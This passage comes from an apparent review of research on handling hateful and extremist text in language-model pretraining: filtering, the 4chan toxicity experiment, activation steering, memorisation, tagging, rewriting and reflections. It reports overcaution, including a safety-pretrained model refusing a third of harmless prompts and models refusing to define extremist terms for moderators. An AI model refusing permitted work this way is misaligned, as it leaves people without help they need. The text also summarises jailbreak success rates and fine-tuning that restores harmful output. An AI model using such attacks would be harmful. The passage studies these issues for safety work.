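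They could instead remove the whole subject, as O'Brien and colleagues did with their blocklist. For Nazism, they would have to discard much of the writing about twentieth-century Europe. General tests might not reveal the damage, since history is a small part of MMLU and is absent from the other three tests in the table. The fluent but false medical answers suggest that a model that had read almost nothing about the Holocaust might invent a history of it when asked. Some of its inventions could be hard to tell from denial.

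Anthropic researchers have tried another way to separate dangerous knowledge from the rest. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) describes GRAM, a method that trains a separate module of the model for each sensitive subject, such as virology. In its summary, Anthropic warns that some capabilities might be so "entangled with general knowledge" that neither filtering nor GRAM could separate them cleanly. The warning is about capabilities with both harmful and legitimate uses, but it seems to apply even more to ideologies.

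Removing the ability to imitate extremist writing could be difficult for a different reason: a capable model might be able to piece it together from other text without ever having read a manifesto. In one of their chess experiments, Marosi and Antal trained models only on games in which nobody ever gave check. When shown a position with the king in check, these models ranked the legal replies almost as well as models trained on all games, because ordinary play had taught them most of what they needed. Extremist tracts also consist largely of things that occur elsewhere, such as complaints about elites, conspiracy theories, praise for one's own people and calls to action. Something similar may happen with pictures. *No Safe Dose* (2026) reports that image generators trained without any images flagged by a safety filter still produced some unsafe ones, even under stricter definitions of "safe".

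Filtering out extremist text might harm a model's ability to recognize it more than the medical results suggest. A model that has never trained on medical words can notice them because they are unfamiliar, but extremists use many of the same words as historians and journalists, only in a different way. Rathi and Radford make this argument about toxic text to explain why models in earlier research became worse at identifying it when they trained on less of it. Content moderators also need to make fine distinctions, such as between propaganda and a report about it, and the filtered models were weakest at fine distinctions within the missing subject. However, the experiment with abstracts suggests that a filtered model could still make some use of a written definition and a few examples from a moderator.

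Token filtering has one promising use here, though none of these researchers tested it. A developer could keep a history book that quotes *Mein Kampf* and apply loss masking only to the quotations. The model would still process the quotations as context and learn to predict the historian's commentary, but it would not be trained to produce Hitler's words. That should reduce recitation with little loss of knowledge. Finding the quotations would be harder than finding medical terms, because a feature that responds to antisemitism would probably respond to the historian's sentences as well. Replacing the quotations with placeholders would be worse, since the model would then be trained on rebuttals without the claims they answer.

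## Does removing hateful text make a model less hateful?

A base model trained without hateful text writes less of it, but is also somewhat worse at recognising such text and may respond less well to post-training. In one experiment, models trained partly on posts from the message board 4chan were less toxic after post-training than models trained without them. The models were small, and no one seems to have repeated the experiment at a larger scale.

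The argument for removing hateful text is that a model learns to predict its corpus, so a corpus with less abuse should produce a model that writes less abuse.

One argument against removing hateful text from training data is that content moderators need a model that can spot it in other people's writing. Another is that the model may need examples of hateful language to learn how it differs from other language. Post-training can only steer the model away from producing hateful language if the model internally distinguishes the two.

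Developers often combine removal with post-training. For its 2026 model Beam, Reflection filtered harmful content out of the corpus, trained a separate copy of the base model on safety principles, and merged what the copy had learned into the final model. It names two categories for removal, sexual material and personal data, and plans to add filters for other individual harms.

### What a toxicity filter does to a base model

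In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023), Shayne Longpre and colleagues trained 28 models of 1.5 billion parameters on different versions of two corpora. For some versions, they scored every document in C4 with Perspective and removed those above a threshold. To measure toxic output, they gave each model prompts designed to draw out abuse and scored the continuations with Perspective. To measure recognition, they fine-tuned each model on labelled examples of offensive and hateful text, then tested it on new ones.

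The table shows how each filter changed the results, in percent, compared with a model trained on all of C4. The last column covers general question answering.

| Documents removed | Share of C4 kept | Toxic output | Recognition | Answering questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The least toxic | 92% | +15.6 | +1.4 | +1.7 |
| Scores above 0.9 | 95% | −9.0 | −0.9 | −0.7 |
| Scores above 0.7 | 86% | −23.8 | −1.6 | −1.2 |
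| Scores above 0.5 | 76% | −35.0 | −1.8 | −2.0 |
| Scores above 0.3 | 61% | −52.1 | −5.2 | −2.7 |

Removing about a quarter of the corpus cut toxic output by a third and recognition by less than 2 percent. Filtering with C4's list of banned words cut recognition by the same amount but reduced toxic output by only 25.6 percent.

The averages understate the loss on difficult cases. With the strictest filter, scores on two of the four recognition tests fell by less than two points. On the other two, which came from a collection of adversarial examples called DynaHate, scores fell from 89.0 to 82.1 and from 84.2 to 75.6. Moderators probably need the most help with difficult cases like these. Every model was fine-tuned on the same labelled examples, but this did not make up for what the filtered model had missed in pretraining.

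Longpre and colleagues recommended that developers prioritize a model's ability to recognize toxic text during pretraining, since they can reduce toxic output later by other means. For models meant to work with toxic text, they even recommended the filter in the first row, which removes the least toxic documents.

There are reasons to be cautious about these results. Each model was trained only once, because of the cost. Perspective was used both to select the documents to remove and to score the output, so the filter may look more effective than it would under a different measure. The strictest filter discarded 39 percent of the corpus, so some of the damage may come from training on less text.

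*Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) separated the effect of removing toxic text from the effect of shrinking the corpus, though only in very small models. The researchers deleted every toxic or hateful sentence from one copy of a small corpus, about 3.4 percent of the total, and the same number of harmless sentences from another copy. Both deletions made the model slightly worse at general tasks, but deleting the toxic sentences reduced its bias considerably more. Removing toxic text can therefore reduce bias because of the text's content, not just because the corpus is smaller.

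### The 4chan experiment

These studies mostly measured models without post-training meant to make them less toxic. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether such post-training changes the result. They trained Olmo-1B, a small model design from the Allen Institute, on C4 mixed with posts from 4chan's "politically incorrect" board, where racist and far-right talk is common. They kept the C4 text at about 20 billion tokens and added 4chan posts in steps of 5 percent, up to 25 percent. They trained each version twice, from different random starting points.

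They then had the models continue 3,000 prompts from each of two collections. ToxiGen contains harmless and toxic statements about 13 groups, including ethnic and sexual minorities and people with disabilities. RealToxicityPrompts (RTP below) contains the openings of web texts that tend to lead to abuse. Perspective scored the toxicity of the continuations from 0 to 100.

The table compares the model trained only on C4 with the one trained on 10 percent 4chan posts. Loss is the average of −log *p* on ordinary web text, so it rises when a treatment damages the model's general ability to predict text.

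| Treatment | C4 only: ToxiGen | C4 only: RTP | C4 only: loss | With 4chan: ToxiGen | With 4chan: RTP | With 4chan: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| Prompt asking for respectful text | 32.1 | 31.0 | 2.62 | 29.1 | 24.8 | 2.62 |
| Training on example answers | 39.3 | 28.0 | 2.68 | 37.6 | 25.8 | 2.71 |
| Preference training | 38.9 | 29.7 | 2.71 | 27.5 | 13.0 | 2.73 |
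| Weak steering | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

The 4chan model was clearly more toxic than the C4 model before any treatment, but clearly less toxic after preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. Its ToxiGen score fell by 22 points, while the C4 model's fell by less than 3. Training on example answers helped the 4chan model much less, so the benefit depends a good deal on the training method.

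Steering changes a model while it is running by shifting the activity in 30 of its attention heads, the components that carry information from one token to another, away from a direction associated with toxicity. Weak steering raised both models' loss by 0.03, but it left the C4 model with a ToxiGen score of 36.3 and the 4chan model with 16.3. Even strong steering only brought the C4 model down to 19.8, and it raised the loss from 2.60 to 2.88, which means the model's typical probability for the correct next token fell by about a quarter.

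Under steering, toxicity was lowest with 10 percent 4chan text and rose with higher percentages, though it stayed below the C4 model's level.

### Separating toxicity from everything else

Li and colleagues think 4chan posts give the model a more distinct internal representation of toxicity. A model represents many features of a text, such as its topic or tone, as directions in the space of its internal activity. It represents more features than the space has dimensions, so the directions have to overlap. If toxicity is rare in the corpus, its direction may overlap heavily with those of more common features.

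Overlap makes steering costly. Let **v** be the direction for toxicity and **u** the direction for some harmless feature, both of length 1. If the program shifts the model's activity by −α**v**, it reduces toxicity by α and changes the harmless feature by

−α(**u** · **v**)

There is no side effect when the two directions are perpendicular, because **u** · **v** is then 0. When they nearly coincide, the harmless feature changes almost as much as toxicity. Li and colleagues therefore define the "entanglement" of feature *i* as its largest overlap with any other feature:

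*E*ᵢ = max |**v**ᵢ · **v**ⱼ|, over all *j* ≠ *i*

The researchers tested the idea in a toy model with 4 dimensions and 12 features, each a simple repeating sequence. Perfectly spaced feature directions would have an average entanglement of 0.43, the lowest possible, but in practice the average was about 0.8. Features that were scarce in the training data were more entangled than the rest, and adding more examples of them brought their entanglement down towards the average.

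In the larger models, the researchers trained a simple classifier, called a probe, on the activity of each attention head to tell toxic statements from harmless ones. On average, the probes were only about one percentage point more accurate in a model trained with 25 percent 4chan posts than in the C4 model. The gain was more noticeable among the best heads, which matter most for steering. Of the 50 tokens closest to the toxicity direction in each model, about 11 were toxic in the 4chan model, compared with 6 in the C4 model.

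This is fairly modest support for the explanation, and some of the steering results fit it poorly. If toxicity were better separated in the 4chan model, steering should damage that model less. But medium and strong steering raised its loss about twice as much as they raised the C4 model's.

The same steering setting may shift one model's activity further than the other's, so comparing the models at a similar loss is fairer. Medium steering of the 4chan model and strong steering of the C4 model both give a loss of nearly 2.9. At those settings, the 4chan model is much less toxic on ToxiGen (8.2 against 19.8) but slightly more toxic on RealToxicityPrompts (14.3 against 13.3). After preference training, the 4chan model was less toxic on both tests at almost the same loss, so that result is better evidence that toxic data can help, whatever the mechanism.

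### Should developers add hateful text?

The experiment doesn't show that developers should stop removing hateful text, partly because it used so much. The smallest amount was 5 percent, while Mendu and colleagues counted only about 0.3 percent of C4 pages as promoting hate or violence. The "clean" model was also trained on C4, so it had probably seen some hateful pages. The experiment therefore tested the effect of adding a large amount of abuse to a fairly ordinary web corpus, not of removing the last fraction of a percent.

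Besides being more toxic than C4, 4chan posts are informal conversations full of slang, and they added up to several billion tokens to the corpus. A model trained on the same amount of text from a friendly forum would have shown whether any of the benefit came from variety. Li and colleagues suggest that linguistic diversity may explain why a moderate share of 4chan posts improved scores on a general knowledge test.

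Another weakness is the reliance on automatic scores, since a model that learned to express contempt politely could score well on Perspective. The results also don't show that the 4chan model is safer against deliberate misuse. With strong steering, automated attacks succeeded on 38.5 percent of 200 harmful requests for the 4chan model and 46 percent for the C4 model, a gap that could be due to chance. Without steering, they succeeded more than 80 percent of the time on the 4chan model and about as often on the C4 model.

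No published study appears to have repeated the experiment with a larger model. The closest follow-up, *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, trained models of 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens, roughly 25 times as much text as the original experiment. One model was trained only on text rated safe. The others were also trained on harmful material that a language model had rewritten with warnings or turned into refusals, which was added from the start of training or after 20 or 60 percent of it. With ordinary text generation, the base model trained only on safe text was the most likely to comply with harmful requests.

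Like Li and colleagues' work, this shows that a model trained only on safe text can turn out less safe. But the safe-only model also wasn't trained on the warnings and refusals, so the result may only show that explanations of harmful material are useful, not that raw abuse is. The researchers also found that harmful and safe text were easier to separate inside models that got the rewritten material earlier.

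Other recent work also supports adding text to the corpus instead of only deleting it. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which studied text about AI systems misbehaving, found that adding stories of well-behaved AI helped more than filtering out the bad examples. It still recommends filtering in some cases, such as for especially harmful examples. In *Beyond Safe Data* (2026), adding comments about safety to the pretraining text improved a model's recall of unsafe answers by more than 10 percentage points compared with using them only in post-training. Rewriting toxic text can work too, though *Detoxification for LLM* (2026) warns that it can flatten sarcasm and emotion.

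### Why toxicity differs from biology

Removing text about dangerous biology made models ignorant of it, and this was hard to reverse, while removing toxic text sometimes made models easier to misuse. O'Brien and colleagues explain the difference by distinguishing knowledge from propensities. A model has to have learned a laboratory protocol to describe it correctly. A propensity is a tendency to respond in a certain way, such as being abusive or going along with a harmful request. It takes no precise knowledge, so a model can acquire it from almost any text.

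The researchers tested this on two models of 1.7 billion parameters from *Safety Pretraining*, one trained on ordinary data and one on data filtered for toxic and harmful text. Both had gone through post-training. They tried to make the models comply with harmful requests, for example by fine-tuning them on 3,900 harmful requests and answers, or by putting examples of compliance in the prompt. GPT-4o graded the answers to 250 new requests on whether the model tried to comply and how well it succeeded.

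The filtered model resisted fine-tuning only slightly better than the unfiltered one, and it was much more vulnerable to examples in the prompt. Circuit breaking, the post-training method from the biology experiment, protected both models fairly well. The two models did about equally well on general tests.

These results fit the explanation but don't establish it. O'Brien and colleagues warn that results from such small models may not hold for large ones. They also measured compliance with harmful requests, and a model that is good at refusing those could still write contemptuously about a minority. The comparison with biology is also loose, because different teams built the two filters and trained the models on different data.

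Earlier studies had found that models trained on less toxic text were harder to teach to refuse toxic requests, but Rathi and Radford found that filtering out medical tokens made models easier to teach to refuse medical requests. Medicine is mostly knowledge in O'Brien and colleagues' sense, so this result gives their explanation some support.

If a model has to learn about hateful text to avoid it, developers need a way to stop the model from writing such text without losing its ability to understand it. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) suggests that this is at least partly possible. The researchers found the parameters most responsible for producing harmful answers and disabled them. The models then produced far fewer harmful answers, but could still detect harmful requests and explain what was wrong with them. Fine-tuning on harmful examples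 restored much of the models' ability to produce harmful answers, so this would not be a reliable safeguard in a model that anyone can download and modify.

### What extremist code words show

Extremist writing contains general hostility and much specialised knowledge, including code words, acronyms and symbols that outsiders don't understand. A moderator who doesn't know them may miss a threat. In *IYKYK*, de Kock, Riabi and colleagues (2026) tested how well language models understand this language. They collected 19.4 million posts from two forums: Stormfront, a white supremacist site, and Incels, a site for a misogynistic movement of men who say they cannot find sexual partners.

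Sociologists who specialise in these groups judged 3,050 words from each forum and classed 399 of the Stormfront words and 1,401 of the Incels words as in-group language. Seven models then did the same task. The best, Llama 3.3 70B, reached an F1 score of 64 percent for Stormfront and 80 percent for Incels. Many Incels terms reuse the same few word parts, which makes them easier to spot. Without those terms, the best score for Incels was 71 percent.

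The researchers also had Llama 3.3 define 300 terms from each forum, and experts graded the definitions. Given only the term and a definition of in-group language, the model defined 44.7 percent of the Incels terms correctly. With full instructions and ten posts that used the term, it got 90.3 percent right. With ten posts, it got only 73.5 percent of the Stormfront terms right, probably because that forum relies more on acronyms and symbols whose meaning a reader cannot work out from context.

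Some of the mistakes would matter a great deal to a moderator. When asked to translate a post, Llama took a slang term for suicide to mean forming romantic relationships, and a reference to committing mass murder to mean feeling extreme distress or rage. In a few cases, models refused to define a term because it was hateful, which is no more useful than a wrong definition to someone assessing a threat.

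Training a classifier on extremist posts made it better at detecting radical text. de Kock and colleagues took a small classifier already trained on social media text, trained it further on about 9 million posts from each forum, and then taught it to rate how radical a text was. Its F1 score, averaged over six levels of radicalisation, rose from 56.4 to 60.0 percent. Training on Incels posts alone helped about as much, even though the rated texts were mainly jihadist and far-right, so extremist movements may share features of language that a classifier can learn from any of them. But training on Stormfront posts alone slightly lowered the classifier's score on the related task of judging how urgently a text called for intervention.

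de Kock and colleagues argue that filtering toxic text out of pretraining data leaves models poorly suited to this work. That is plausible, but they did not compare models pretrained with and without such text, and Meta has not published Llama's training data.

If the distinction between knowledge and propensities is right, filtering out extremist forums could make a model worse at understanding extremist posts without making it much less capable of writing hostile ones. Code words have specific meanings and come largely from a few sites, so a filter could remove much of what a model would learn about them. Expressing contempt for a group takes only ordinary words, which the filter would leave in thousands of other places. Developers could limit the damage by keeping glossaries of extremist terms, such as the Anti-Defamation League's, in the training data, provided their filters do not misclassify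 them as hate speech.

Nobody seems to have tested this by pretraining otherwise identical language models with and without extremist texts. Two experiments come close. Li and colleagues trained language models on posts from a board with plenty of extremist talk, but they measured only toxicity, with an automatic score. de Kock and colleagues used posts from extremist forums and labels from experts, but they trained a classifier, which cannot write, so they could not test what a model would produce. A better test would have experts judge both what the models recognise and what they write.

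de Kock and colleagues suggest using different models for different jobs, one kind to write text and another to monitor extremism. A company could then filter its chatbot's corpus strictly and train a separate classifier on extremist posts for its moderators. They follow a similar policy themselves by giving their data and models only to verified researchers. This would work well for a large platform with its own moderation team. It would help less when a teacher or a worried parent pastes an unfamiliar phrase into an ordinary chatbot and asks what it means.

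## What can weighting, labelling and rewriting do that removal cannot?

Developers who keep a text in the corpus can choose how often and at what stage the model trains on it, and what label or explanation to attach. Training on the text fewer times makes the model much less likely to recite it, and the model should lose little knowledge if other documents cover the same facts. Labels and explanations can make a model less likely to write harmful text even when it trains on such text. So far, researchers have shown this effect only in small models, and nobody seems to have tested it on extremist text.

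### Counting the readings

Developers control how often a model reads a source by setting its mixture weight. If *w* is the weight, *T* the number of tokens in the whole training run and *n* the number of tokens in the source, then

passes over the source = *wT* / *n*

In a training run of 1 trillion tokens, a 100-million-token source with a weight of 0.1 percent supplies 1 billion tokens, so the model trains on the source 10 times. At a weight of 0.001 percent, the source supplies only 10 million tokens, so the model trains on a tenth of it once. If the training program picks that tenth at random, this weight amounts to removing nine in ten of the source's documents at random.

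Duplicates increase how often a model trains on a text. If a forum contains 50 copies of a pamphlet and the model trains on a random tenth of the forum, it will still train on the pamphlet about five times.

Each time a model trains on a passage, the exact wording becomes slightly more probable. These small gains greatly increase the chance of recitation, because the model has to get a long run of tokens right. If the probability of each correct token rises from 90 to 98 percent, the chance of reciting a 50-token passage rises from about 0.5 percent to 36 percent. Knowing a fact doesn't require exact wording, because a model can express it in many different words.

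Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, measured the effect of repetition in GPT-Neo, a family of open models with up to 6 billion parameters. They took passages that occurred between 2 and 900 times in the training corpus, gave the models the opening of each, and checked whether the next 50 tokens matched exactly. The share of matches rose with the logarithm of the number of copies, so going from 5 copies to 50 added about as much as going from 50 to 500. Models rarely recited passages with only a few copies, but it did happen. Longer openings drew out more: the largest model recited 33 percent of the test passages after an opening of 50 tokens and 65 percent after 450. (These figures are high because the test deliberately included many heavily repeated passages.)

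Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022), in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, had models generate text without a prompt. The models produced passages that appeared 10 times in the training data about 1,000 times as often as passages that appeared once. If that pattern held for any number of copies, doubling the copies of a single passage would make a model produce it eight times as often. But in the model they tested, doubling the number of passes over the entire corpus only about tripled the amount of training text produced. One likely reason for the difference is that extra passes also repeat everything else.

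Neither study could fully separate the effect of repetition from the effect of the kind of text. People copy some kinds of text, such as licences and advertisements, much more than others, and these may also be easier to memorise. *Hubble* avoids this problem by assigning the number of copies at random. The researchers inserted book passages, made-up biographies and other texts into a training corpus up to 256 times each. They trained models of 8 billion parameters on two corpora, of 100 billion and 500 billion tokens, that contained the same insertions.

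In the larger corpus, memorisation rose more slowly with the number of copies on nearly every test. Both models were trained on each inserted text equally often, so the difference came from the text's share of the training data. In the smaller corpus, 4 copies of a Wikipedia passage measurably improved the model's predictions of it, but exact recall became detectable only at 16. Models with 8 billion parameters also memorised texts after fewer copies than models with 1 billion. Commercial models are much larger and train on much larger corpora, which have opposite effects, so it is hard to guess how many copies they need to memorise a text.

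Recitation also depends on the form of the copies. In *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining*, Tobias von Arx and Tanguy Dieudonné (2026) repeated excerpts from old books up to 128 times in the training data of two models with 3 billion parameters. One model was trained in the ordinary way and recited more as the number of copies rose, though each extra copy added less. The other was trained to fill gaps, so each copy was cut into pieces at different points. It recited about a third fewer of the test passages than the ordinary model overall, but slightly more of those repeated 128 times, so cutting up the text delayed recitation but did not prevent it.

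Ball and Hackemann read the research as suggesting that large models do not detectably memorise most of the sequences they train on. That is reassuring about an obscure blog post, but less so about a famous manifesto, which may have hundreds of copies and many more partial quotations.

Developers can give facts more weight without doing the same for any particular wording. In another *Hubble* experiment, models trained on many paraphrases of the made-up biographies instead of exact copies could still supply the personal details. When given only a person's name, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on many paraphrases did better than the one trained on as many exact copies. Including seven different histories would therefore be a better way to strengthen a model's knowledge of *Mein Kampf* than repeating one history seven times, which could also teach the model the passages that the history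 quotes.

### Removing the extra copies

The most direct way to reduce repetition is deduplication, in which a program finds copies of a text and removes all but one. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2022) reports that the C4 dataset contained one 61-word sentence more than 60,000 times. Models trained on deduplicated data produced memorised text a tenth as often and reached the same or better accuracy in fewer training steps. Kandpal and colleagues tested a pair of these models with a different measure and found about a twentyfold reduction.

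Programs that look for exact copies miss copies with small changes. According to *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024), these near-copies also contribute to memorisation. A tenth of the passages that occur 32 times in The Pile, a large public corpus, have more than 32 additional near-copies. Extremist texts could easily have many near-copies, since people repost them with new titles, corrected spelling or updated names.

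OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* (2022) reported that earlier versions of the company's image generator sometimes reproduced training images. Nearly all were simple graphics with many near-copies in the dataset, such as the same clock showing different times. OpenAI removed near-copies, which cut the dataset by almost a quarter, and trained a new model on the remaining data. It then searched again for reproduced images using 50,000 prompts and found none. Human judges slightly preferred the new model's pictures.

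Deduplication also keeps one copy of a repeated text, usually without regard to context. If a pamphlet appears once on its author's website and once inside a scholarly edition, a program that compares paragraphs could keep the website copy, which has no commentary, and cut the quoted text out of the edition. Developers could prevent this by having the program keep the copy with commentary, but they would need a way to identify it.

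### The same unsafe images in two datasets

For some kinds of output, the share of unwanted material also seems to matter more than the amount. *No Safe Dose*, published in May 2026, trained the same image generator on datasets with different shares of unsafe images, such as violent or sexual ones. It then gave each model 9,000 adversarial prompts, meant to draw out unsafe images, and 1,000 safe prompts. The table shows the percentage of the resulting images that a classifier judged unsafe.

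| Training images | Unsafe images among them | Unsafe share | All prompts | Adversarial prompts | Safe prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 8 million | None | 0% | 16.6 | 18.3 | 1.2 |
| About 8 million | 96,000 | 1.2% | 20.6 | 22.8 | 0.9 |
| 1 million | 12,100 | 1.2% | 21.5 | 23.8 | 0.6 |
| 1 million | 96,000 | 9.6% | 26.2 | 29.0 | 1.5 |

The second and fourth models trained on the same 96,000 unsafe images, but the fourth produced more unsafe output because those images made up a larger share of its data. The second and third models had the same share of unsafe images but very different numbers of them, and their results did not differ significantly. Nearly all of the effect appeared under adversarial prompts. With safe prompts, about 1 percent of the generated images were unsafe, whatever the model had trained on.

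Every model processed 25.6 million images in total, so it went through a dataset of 8 million about three times and a dataset of 1 million about 26 times. The fourth model therefore saw each unsafe image eight times as often as the second, which complicates the comparison. To test whether this explained the result, the researchers trained another model with 0.6 percent unsafe images for twice as long. This doubled how often it saw each unsafe image, but unsafe output rose only from 18.4 to 18.8 percent. This supports the view that the share of unsafe images matters more than how often the model sees them, at least over that range.

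In *No Safe Dose*, the second model produced 20.6 percent unsafe output when 1.2 percent of its training images were unsafe, and 16.6 percent when none were. The unsafe images therefore added only 4 percentage points, so the paper overstates their role when it describes the result as a 17-fold amplification. The researchers suspect that the model can assemble an unsafe picture from safe parts. Further training on a small collection of entirely safe, attractive images raised its rate to 25.3 percent, perhaps because it became better at producing realistic pictures of any kind.

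The experiment found no clear link between the share of unsafe training data and hateful images, the category closest to extremism. The link was strongest for nudity and sexual content. A model may need examples to draw a naked body, but whether a scene is hateful often depends on what harmless things mean when they are combined. The same may be true of extremist writing, so diluting it might prevent imitation less effectively than recitation.

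### Correcting a filter's side effects

Weighting can also repair some of the damage that a filter does. Before training DALL·E 2, OpenAI filtered out violent and sexual images. It compared versions of an earlier image generator trained with and without the filter. Given the prompt "a ceo", the version trained without the filter produced more men than women, and the other produced almost only men. The filter had reduced the frequency of the word "woman" in captions by 14 percent and that of "man" by only 6 percent, possibly because the original data often showed women in sexualised contexts.

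OpenAI corrected this by giving more weight to the kinds of images that the filter had made scarcer. Suppose a dataset is half cats and half dogs, and a filter removes 50 percent of the cats and 75 percent of the dogs. Two thirds of the remaining images are cats, but counting each dog twice restores the balance. To do this without listing every affected group, OpenAI trained a classifier to guess whether an image *x* came from the unfiltered or the filtered dataset. Each image then received the weight

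*P*(unfiltered | *x*) / *P*(filtered | *x*)

If the classifier gives an image an 80 percent chance of coming from the unfiltered data, the image's weight is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. With these weights, the frequencies of both "man" and "woman" were within about 1 percent of their original values.

The same method could be used on text. C4's word list kept 58 percent of documents in African American English and 93.8 percent of those in white-aligned English, so giving the surviving documents in the first group a weight of 0.938 / 0.58, or about 1.6, would restore the original ratio. But weighting cannot restore content that the filter removed entirely. If a filter deletes all testimony that quotes threats, for example, giving the remaining documents more weight will not bring it back. Where only a few suitable documents survive, high weights also mean repeating them many times, which makes the model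 more likely to recite them.

### Tags for good and bad text

Another option is to keep a text and label it. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) scored every sentence of a training corpus with a toxicity classifier. They put a "good" tag in front of sentences below a toxicity threshold and a "bad" tag in front of the rest, then trained a model on all of it in the usual way. To get ordinary output, they prompted the model with the "good" tag.

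To see why this can work, let *p*(*x*) be the probability that a model trained on unmarked text will write a sentence *x*. That model learns to imitate a mixture:

*p*(*x*) = *p*(good) × *p*(*x* | good) + *p*(bad) × *p*(*x* | bad)

Tags let the model learn good and bad sentences separately, so developers can ask it for only the good kind. Filtering has a similar aim, but the model then learns nothing from the bad sentences. With tags, it can still learn vocabulary, grammar and facts from them.

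Korbak and colleagues tested this on models of 124 million parameters. They had each model write 4,096 short texts and used the same classifier to estimate how likely each text was to be toxic. The average estimate was 1.41 percent for the ordinary model and 0.11 percent for the one trained with tags. Of the methods they compared, including filtering, tagging gave the best balance between low toxicity and general ability. Adding tags only in later fine-tuning reduced toxicity much less. On a separate task about the style of program code, filtering reduced violations slightly more than tagging did.

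These models were tiny, and the results may make the method look better than it is because the same classifier supplied the tags and scored the output. A company that runs a model on its own computers can always insert the "good" tag, but anyone who downloads the model can insert the "bad" one and get the writing that developers wanted to avoid. That could help a moderation team that needs realistic test examples.

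Tagging sentences works better for quotations than removing whole documents. In a history of Nazism, a classifier could tag Hitler's sentences as bad and the historian's as good, and the model would still train on them together. But the classifier would have to label the historian's sentences correctly, and many of those also describe hatred. If it tagged a survivor's account as bad, the account would stay in the corpus, but the model would learn not to write like the survivor.

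### Rewriting with context

Maini and colleagues went further in *Safety Pretraining* by rewriting harmful web pages. They scored pages from 0 to 5 for harmfulness, then used an 8-billion-parameter model to turn the harmful ones into explanations, with 12 prompts for formats such as podcasts and classroom lectures. They instructed the model to give context before any sensitive idea and to write sentences that would be harmless even in isolation. This produced more than 100 billion tokens of new text. One stated aim was for models to learn about events like the Holocaust together with their tragic consequences.

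The team turned the most harmful pages, those scoring 4 or 5, into conversations in which someone asks for something harmful and an assistant politely declines, explains why and sometimes suggests an alternative. They rewrote other pages as moral lessons in the style of blogs and articles. They also inserted a tag into harmful passages during pretraining. While the finished model writes, a search procedure compares possible continuations and favours those less likely to be followed by the tag.

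With all of these measures, the share of successful attacks on a 1.7-billion-parameter model fell from 38.8 to 8.4 percent, with no loss on standard tests of ability. But some of the protection may come from refusing too much. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* tested the model in 2026 and found that it refused 33.2 percent of harmless prompts. With that paper's post-training instead, the same base model refused only 17.3 percent, but more attacks succeeded.

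One published example shows a weakness of rewriting, which can make a factual record of a crime gentler but less informative. The original is a web page for a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota. It gives the place and year, describes the victims' bodies, and adds that such postcards were popular souvenirs in the United States. In the rewrite, a child asks about a picture from "a long time ago", and a parent explains that lynchings were hurtful and connected to racism. The printed opening of the rewrite leaves out the place, the year and the souvenir trade.

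Rewriting also lets the rewriting model strongly influence what the new model learns about history. No team could check 100 billion tokens by hand, so details it invented could go unnoticed. Moderators would also lose the original wording.

### Attaching a comment

*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* leaves the original wording in place and adds comments. The researchers wrote a "constitution", a list of values they wanted the model to hold. They had another model write short first-person reflections on documents in light of those values, and inserted each one at a random point in its document. The reflections average 53 tokens and respond only to the text before them. The researchers did this for every document their classifier rated harmful and for an equal amount of harmless text, together about a tenth of all documents, which added 0.55 percent to the training data.

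The experiment compared five models of 3 billion parameters, trained on 500 billion tokens. One was trained without reflections, and another without the harmful documents. The other three were trained on reflections during the main part of pretraining, during its final stage, or during both. All five then had the same post-training on answers written with the same constitution.

Models trained on reflections from the start followed the constitution best. They also did best on moral dilemmas that the training had not covered, such as whether an AI system should report fabricated results in a trial of a life-saving drug. On these dilemmas, the model with reflections throughout pretraining did 18 percentage points better than the ordinary model and 19 points better than the one with reflections only at the end. In a smaller experiment, the gaps were only about 2 and 4 points. All three models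 with reflections were also better than the filtered and ordinary models at resisting attempts to make them comply with harmful requests. Training on reflections only at the end was enough to produce this resistance.

This is the closest available comparison between removing harmful text and keeping it with an explanation, and explanation did better. But the filtered model received no reflections on harmless text either, so the comparison partly measures the value of extra moral instruction. A more revealing test, on smaller models, kept the reflections but did not train the model to predict the harmful documents. That model followed the constitution little better than the ordinary model. Training on the documents seems to contribute something, though this was a single run at a small scale. The result is also a reason for caution about masking the loss on extremist quotations, since masking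 might weaken what a model learns from the commentary.

The benefits depend on post-training. On the moral dilemmas, the benefits appeared only when the post-training answers resembled the reflections. Further training on chemistry lessons raised the success rate of direct harmful requests from about 2 percent to between 20 and 60 percent, depending on the model. Mixing a few thousand safety examples into the lessons prevented this increase.

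None of these tests measured recitation. The model still trains on every word of the original, so a comment should do nothing to stop it from memorising a text that appears often enough.

### What a model reads first and last

Developers can also change the order of the training data. In the *Hubble* experiments, 1-billion-parameter models did not remember the inserted texts if all the copies came in the first quarter of training. The models memorised more when all the copies came in the last quarter than when they were spread evenly. *Hubble* therefore recommends putting sensitive text early in training.

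*Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) complicates this advice by finding that a lot of memorisation in Pythia, another family of open models, happens early in training. The two results are compatible if the texts Pythia memorised appeared again later in training, as natural duplicates usually do. Moving one copy of a pamphlet to the start would then achieve little if other copies remained in the rest of the corpus.

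Text used at the end of pretraining can have effects that tests do not immediately show. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) continued pretraining six copies of a partly trained model with 1 billion parameters, each on 500 million tokens of a different kind of text. One copy received ordinary web text, and another received safety text, made up of harmful scenarios, unsafe draft answers and critiques of them. The researchers then used the same examples to train all six models to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. At that point the models behaved almost identically.

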